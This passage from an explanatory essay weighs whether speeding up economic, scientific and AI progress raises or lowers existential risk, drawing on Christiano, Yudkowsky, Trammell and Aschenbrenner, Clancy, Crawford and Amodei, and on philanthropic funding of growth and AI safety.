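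| What doubling the speed does to the yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe at normal speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ζ = 0, pure state risk) | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Doubles it (ζ = 1, a fixed risk per invention) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Quadruples it (ζ = 2, haste makes each invention riskier) | 9.5% | 18.1% |

In these terms, Christiano's claim is that ζ is close to 1.

Safety spending can make the result favour faster growth again. If two risky experiments run at once, the same wastewater monitoring can guard against both, so protection costs less than if they ran one after the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this effect, since each laboratory, for instance, still needs its own safety equipment.

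In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth lets people both consume more and be safer. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the best rate can still be finite because, if hurried experiments are disproportionately dangerous, going faster lowers state risk but raises transition risk.

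Suppose, for example, that at normal speed a stage carries a cumulative state hazard of 0.1 and a transition hazard of 0.025, and that ζ is 2 for the transition part. At speed s the total hazard is 0.1/s + 0.025s, which is about 0.21 at half speed, 0.125 at normal speed, 0.1 at double speed and 0.125 at four times normal speed. Without state risk, only the second term would remain, and slower would always be safer.

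All of this assumes that safety keeps up with technology, or that policy adjusts to it. The 2024 paper gives an example in which neither happens. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time in years, and the hazard rate is technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2). The second factor represents policies and tools that improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. If k is 0, technology stands still, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If k is 0.5, the chance is 14%. If k is 1 or more, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Stagnation is the safest choice in this example because safety improves even when technology stands still.

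### The 2013 argument about AI

Yudkowsky had made an argument of this kind in 2013, when he asked whether slower economic growth would be good news. He expected the future to depend on a race between friendly AI and AI with goals that would be disastrous for humanity. He thought that making AI friendly would take a long chain of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers could not shorten it much. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to assemble from separate pieces, so more people and computing power would help more. Because growth supplies both, he thought it would speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He therefore preferred the deadline for making AI friendly to fall in 2055 rather than 2035. He later added that he wasn't proposing that anyone deliberately slow the world economy.

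Christiano replied in the comments that this story depended on five claims, including that the type of AI would be the most important influence on the future, that it would arrive quite soon, and that the main obstacle to safety was work that had to be done in sequence. He thought none of the five was more likely than not, and put the chance of all five being true below 1%. He guessed that even if the story were true, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, which he called "a ridiculously tiny effect". He guessed that the benefit from a lower cumulative risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

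Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks improbable if you break it into enough steps. He merged some of Christiano's claims, dismissed the one about timing as irrelevant, and gave odds for the rest. Multiplying his odds makes the story at least about 50% likely. He also thought the direction of the effect mattered more than its size, since growth had no obvious benefit to the distant future that would outweigh it. Christiano thought it did have such a benefit, because people under pressure from war or social collapse would be more likely to run an unsafe AI, and better education would help them recognise a correct argument for waiting.

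The effect looks larger when measured per year of progress, like the other estimates. If 1% higher productivity for a year brings progress forward by about a hundredth of a year, bringing it forward by a full year does 100 times as much harm. On Christiano's numbers, that is a loss of 0.002% of the future's value. With Yudkowsky's odds and Christiano's guess about the size of the harm, the loss is about 0.1%, as large as the benefit of skipping a year at Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumed hazard of 0.1%. These figures come from multiplying rough guesses, but they show that the two effects could easily cancel out.

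Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky proposed a better way to ask the question. Suppose the previous century's progress had taken ten fewer years, so that the world reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. Would it be better or worse placed to make AI safe? The two disagreed about what would not speed up along with growth. Christiano thought it was mostly bad things, such as wars and accidents, while Yudkowsky thought it was careful thought and the slow spread of concern about the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that the debate had made him question his view, though not yet reject it.

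Extra time helps only if people use it to improve safety. In Gan's model, an AI developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path after a delay. In one scenario, this reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough to keep the developer within its limits on monthly risk and delay. The scenario's inputs come from one forecasting group's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

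### What if faster science brings dangerous biology?

Matt Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified a narrower version of the problem in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), a report first posted in 2023. Clancy compares the past benefits of science for incomes and health with the harm of reaching a dangerous period sooner. In that period, many more people can engineer deadly viruses, and the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps.

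In Clancy's preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good, before counting such dangers, as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no chance that science ends civilisation, faster science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year on average, or 12 million people in a world of eight billion.

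To estimate the dangers, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 170 forecasters. Half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, and half were experts in the relevant fields. They forecast alone, then revised their answers while debating within their own group and with the other. The median superforecaster's final forecast was a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert's was just over 10%.

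Clancy converts the forecasts into yearly risks for the model. The experts' figure for added deaths is about 20 times the superforecasters', but both are well below 0.15% a year. So if terrible pandemics were the worst outcome science could cause, Clancy would favour speeding up science under either forecast.

Including the risk of extinction changes the result. The experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' estimate, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' estimate, the break-even point is far higher, at about 14,000 years if it rises in proportion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who accepts their estimate could still oppose faster science if they expect humanity to last a million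 years, as in the shortest of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios.

That conclusion holds only if faster science brings the dangerous period closer without also helping to end it. In Clancy's example, AI developed outside the universities might eventually provide a defence against engineered viruses, and speeding up academic biology would not make that defence arrive sooner. The world would then spend longer with the weapons but without the defence. But if the defence comes from the same science as the weapons, faster science brings both forward and shortens the time between them.

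## What did the argument change in thinking about AI and the choice of causes?

At the end of his essay, Christiano writes that faster progress in AI would be "a huge boon for this generation's welfare". But he thinks understanding where AI is going and how it will develop is probably more important, because it makes a bad outcome less likely, while faster progress only makes AI arrive sooner.

Christiano expects work on understanding AI to change the world much less than work on building it, but he doesn't think this settles which is better. Suppose one group of researchers brings AI, and everything else with it, forward by a month, while another lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. The first group affects billions of lives. But if faster progress mainly protects against natural disasters, a month is worth at most about one ten-millionth of the future's value,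 so the second group does about ten times as much good in the long run.

Christiano also ranks better decision-making, and probably higher intelligence, above other gains in productivity such as automation. He therefore favours research on cognitive enhancement and collective decisions over the usual entrepreneurial projects.

Third, Christiano suspects that relieving poverty speeds up progress and helps people for the next 200 years, but he sees little reason to think it makes society better in the very long run. Carl Shulman has described one way it might help. Suppose someone saved a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when about seven million people were alive. Shulman estimated that the extra person would have brought all later progress forward by about 1/500,000 of a year. With seven billion people now alive, that comes to 14,000 extra years of life, 700 times what the child gained.

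By the same reasoning, the head start would be much smaller today. One person living forty years longer in a world of eight billion would advance progress by about a sixth of a second. That could still add up to many lives if the future is huge, but it is a general speed-up, so Christiano's argument fully applies.

### Tracing the influence

These conclusions don't depend on AI being special, and the central idea is older than the essay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, discussed differential intellectual progress in 2013. Christiano's main contribution was to explain why the good record of past progress is such weak evidence against the idea.

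Later posts on the Effective Altruism Forum cite the essay, and one reader who had returned to it several times over a decade recommended it because important people in AI were still making the argument it answers. But it is much easier to find people who agree with the essay than people it influenced. One forum user worried in a post that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, was recommending technology start-ups without mentioning that faster progress might do harm. The user suggested that people assume growth is neutral on average, then ask whether their own project would still do good. Projects that help countries cooperate would pass, for example. This test is close to Christiano's, but the link to his essay came from a commenter.

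In 2021 Karnofsky, whom Christiano had named as his opponent, drew a similar distinction between "rowing", which gets the world to its destination faster, and "steering", which changes the destination. By then the idea was common among people concerned with the far future, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that Karnofsky got the idea from Christiano. Ord's 2024 essay for Forethought isn't good evidence of influence either, since Ord didn't recall reading Christiano's essay.

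### When is faster AI progress bad?

Christiano returned to the question of speed in a 2023 forum comment. By then he thought faster AI progress was probably harmful, but less so than it looked, because faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later.

If AI systems became as impressive this year as they would otherwise have been next year, investors and engineers would respond, but building data centres, training people and developing products would still take time. Christiano thought it plausible that the one-year jump would bring the most powerful systems forward by only half a year. The world would then lose a year of preparation now and gain half a year shortly before those systems arrive. If a year of preparation at that later stage is worth twice as much as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel out.

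More generally, if the world gets back a fraction r of each year it loses, it breaks even when later years are worth 1/r times as much as present ones. That is twice as much for r = 0.5 and five times as much for r = 0.2. If r is zero, the speed-up can never make up for the lost time in this way.

Christiano valued later years more because people invest more in safety as the danger gets closer, and researchers can study systems more like the dangerous ones. He thought most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. He guessed that faster progress had switched from good to bad around GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the world would probably be better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, with more time to respond and more good safety research already done.

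The people he was arguing with put the switch at GPT-2, a year earlier. They also doubted that the field was bound to end up with large general-purpose language models. If success with those models is what drew everyone to them, an early demonstration can send the field down a more dangerous path, as well as use up progress that was coming anyway. They also pointed out that people who become aware of AI risk have sometimes responded by pushing AI forward harder.

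Another participant, from the research group AI Impacts, described preliminary work on past technologies which suggested that a large advance had no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. That would put r near zero. But the data were limited and the analysis was rough. The trends were also mostly exponential, so they provide little evidence about a field that is running out of easy gains.

The claim that later years are worth more has better support. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, Alexander Berger reports that by early 2025 more capable AI had made experimental safety work easier. Money and talent now limited the work, where earlier the limit had been a lack of useful lines of research. The funder raised its giving to technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Christiano had allowed for something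 like this in 2023. He wrote that he might later conclude that good safety work hadn't really begun until researchers had systems in which they could study the risks, and that faster progress in 2023 would then have been beneficial after all.

The 2023 comment makes an important addition to the essay by considering what happens when only AI speeds up. In the essay's story of 1800 and 1900, all progress speeds up together, and the time between dangers matters little. When AI speeds up alone, the amount of time left for preparation matters, as does the stage at which it comes. Speeding up AI alone is a kind of differential progress, and the essay never suggested that it would be harmless.

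### Can anyone change the direction?

The critic who argued with Christiano about asteroids also made a more practical objection. The critic said that people know how to speed up progress, but questioned whether anyone had shown that they can change its direction, or that they would know which direction is better.

Christiano replied that research on institutions, human cognition and decision-making had succeeded before and that more could be done. The critic asked what improving institutions would mean in practice. Another commenter suggested that in 1800 or 1900 it would have meant working for international cooperation and better legal systems, but admitted that easy, concrete examples are hard to find because people have usually acted on them already. One list of ways to shift the balance ranged from research on controlling AI to deliberately destroying wealth, so agreeing that direction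 matters seems to leave much of what to do undecided.

Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, and Jason Crawford, a leading advocate of progress, take up the same problem in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* Crawford accepts that society can and should steer technology, but he hears far more people recommend this in the abstract than analyse what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he argues, the idea easily turns into a general call to slow down or stop.

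Collier answers by citing the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work, which includes security protocols for machines that make DNA, monitoring wastewater for viruses, and ultraviolet light that kills germs. These are good examples because each makes an attack harder or an outbreak easier to contain, without helping attackers much. In AI it is harder to find work that helps only one side.

Collier also gives, perhaps without meaning to, one of the best reasons for doubt. When Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought the world might need to build advanced AI faster to protect people from self-replicating nanotechnology. Someone who followed that advice in 2002 would have sped up the technology that now worries people most.

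A steering effort doesn't have to be reliable to beat a speed-up, though. For example, a project might lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if its backers are right about the direction and raise it by the same amount if they are wrong. If they have a 55% chance of being right, the project lowers the risk by 0.01 points in expectation. With natural risks of one in 870,000 a year, progress would have to arrive 87 years sooner to achieve the same reduction. But if the backers have no idea whether their chance of being right is 55% or 45%, the calculation gives them no reason to act. This doubt about direction is a version of the one Karnofsky raised in 2013, and it applies much more to AI policy than to germ-killing lamps.

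The argument also applies to speeding things up. 80,000 Hours interviewed Clancy partly about whether anyone can speed up good science without also speeding up bad science. If no one can, a funder who ignores the direction of science still affects that direction.

### Growth rates and short futures

The "progress studies" movement tries to understand what causes progress and get more of it. Clancy recalls in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* that the economist Tyler Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison helped start it with a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*. They pointed out that if living standards rise by 1% a year, children will be 35% better off than their parents by adulthood, while at 3% they will be about two and a half times as well off.

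Crawford used this kind of reasoning in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. When someone asked why it would matter whether progress comes a few hundred years sooner, he replied that he cares about the growth rate, not a fixed number of years. Over 500 years, 3% growth gives about 21 doublings and 2% growth gives about 14, so people in the faster-growing world end up more than 100 times richer. But growth at either rate has to end within thousands of years at most, and after that the faster-growing world is again only some years ahead.

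Crawford didn't trust anyone, himself included, to extrapolate that far. He suggested that value might lie in how people arrange matter, and there are many more arrangements than atoms. He asked whether people are so sure growth is a brief phase that they would delay its end by as long as civilisation has existed. The reply was that physics might well be wrong in some such way, but nobody knows how to act on that possibility, whereas people can do things now to make extinction less likely.

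Their values also differ. Crawford cares more about people who exist than about people who might, and he describes his morality as enlightened egoism rather than altruism. He wants civilisation to last for billions of years, but he dislikes the idea of people suffering today for the sake of those who don't exist yet. Learning more about the plateau won't resolve this difference. In his essay, Christiano concedes that the case for progress is right for people who care mainly about the next century or so.

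Cowen's disagreement is more about the facts. He doesn't discount the future, but he has guessed, only half seriously, that humanity has 700 or 800 years left, which is not much longer than the 500 years for which Christiano was willing to accept the common argument. If Cowen's guess is right, faster growth could matter for most of humanity's remaining future. But a civilisation with an expected 700 years left has about a 0.14% chance of ending each year, and halving that risk would add another 700 years on average, so growth takes priority only if people can do very little to reduce the risk.

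Crawford's one argument that could matter even on Christiano's terms is that progress is fragile. In his view, earlier periods of invention were brief and died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. A permanent end to growth would itself be an existential catastrophe, so lowering the chance of it by 1% would be worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 1%. Christiano saw no sign of such a danger in a thousand years of nearly continuous technological advance. Crawford points to a slowdown over the past fifty years, but that is very weak evidence of a permanent halt.

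### Ten per cent growth or nine?

The argument Christiano was answering is still current in the AI industry. In August 2025, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Amodei had spoken of AI producing economic growth of 10% a year. Collison asked whether the big risk was therefore that slightly bad regulation would slow AI down and leave people without its benefits.

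Amodei said he understood the harm delay could do, since members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. But he thought some of AI's dangers could threaten civilisation, and he would accept 9% growth instead of 10% to guard against them. He wanted to direct AI development rather than stop it. He thought a pause was impossible, because rival countries would not stop and even modest measures faced opposition backed by trillions of dollars.

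The next day a commenter replied to Collison's question with a summary of Christiano's essay. When the exchange reached LessWrong, someone objected that the essay assumes people care about the distant future as much as the near future, when very few do.

If the economy grew at 9% a year instead of 10%, after ten years it would be about 9% smaller, or about a year behind. The table shows how much that one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction to be worthwhile.

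| Whose interests count, and what delay costs them | Cut in the chance of extinction that would justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if faster AI would have prevented every death that year | 1 in 130 |
| Everyone, present and future, at Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumed hazard | 1 in 1,400 |
| Everyone, present and future, with natural disasters the only cost | 1 in 870,000 |

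The first row uses the roughly 60 million people who die each year. It leaves out the other benefits of growth, but it also assumes that AI would have saved all of them, which strongly favors speed. So the LessWrong objection is correct that Christiano's conclusion depends on caring about future people, but Amodei's bargain could be worthwhile even if we don't count them. If the insurance cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would pass even the first row's test.

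### A funder of both

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds work on both sides of this argument. It grew out of a project at Karnofsky's GiveWell. Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, promised at least $120 million over three years to speed up growth and scientific progress and to lower the cost of living. Half the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Patrick Collison was among the other donors. That minimum averages $40 million a year, about a quarter of what the organisation gave to technical AI safety in 2025.

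On the Effective Altruism Forum, Berger explained the fund's standard for grants. On the scale used in Clancy's earlier report, ordinary science funding scores about 70, but the organisation wants its grants to score about 2,100. So the fund generally has to find policy changes, such as easier rules for building homes, that do about thirty times as much good per dollar as paying for research. Berger also said that different donors have different preferences, and that it is increasingly misleading to treat the organisation as a single funder. Its support for both causes is therefore not a judgment about which matters more in the long run.

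Berger was sceptical of his colleagues' interest in AI when he joined to work on global health. In an interview published in September, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he told the journalist Ben Smith that the early bets on AI safety now look "quite prescient". He explained that AI had seemed to offer a low probability of a very large effect. Christiano would recognise that reasoning, but it doesn't require his argument about growth.

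The Abundance and Growth Fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* argues that people who live through fast, widely shared growth are less likely to see the world as zero-sum, and so support better policies. This is one of the few ways that the rate of growth, rather than the level of wealth, might improve humanity's long-run chances. Christiano granted that there was some evidence for such an effect but considered it speculative.

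Clancy, who leads the fund, has estimated the dollar value of a small speed-up in growth. In the example, American income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, and growth then returns to 2%. With income at about $90,000, that adds $90 a year per person. The average American is about 40, so Clancy counts this gain for 25 years, until retirement. Across 340 million people, the total is $765 billion.

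Clancy then adds health. American life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years each year, and 5% faster progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of a range used by the US government, the extra days are worth $479 billion, which brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

A fuller version of the model, described in Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (April 2026), gives the same figure. It follows the economy for 300 years and calculates how much money, paid now, would fully compensate people for going without the policy. It includes Americans not yet born, but money set aside for them can earn interest in the meantime. At 3% a year, compensating someone 300 years from now for the loss of a dollar would take about a hundredth of a cent today. The calculation leaves out the people on Christiano's plateau, who would live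 thousands of years later.

So Clancy's estimate and Christiano's essay can both be right. But the estimate leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which Clancy had included in the earlier report on dangerous biology. If a year of life is worth $282,000 and the average American has about forty years left, the lives of everyone now in the country are worth about $3,800 trillion. If the faster year also raised the chance of human extinction by one in 3,000, the expected loss would cancel the entire $1.2 trillion gain, even for someone who cares only about Americans alive today.
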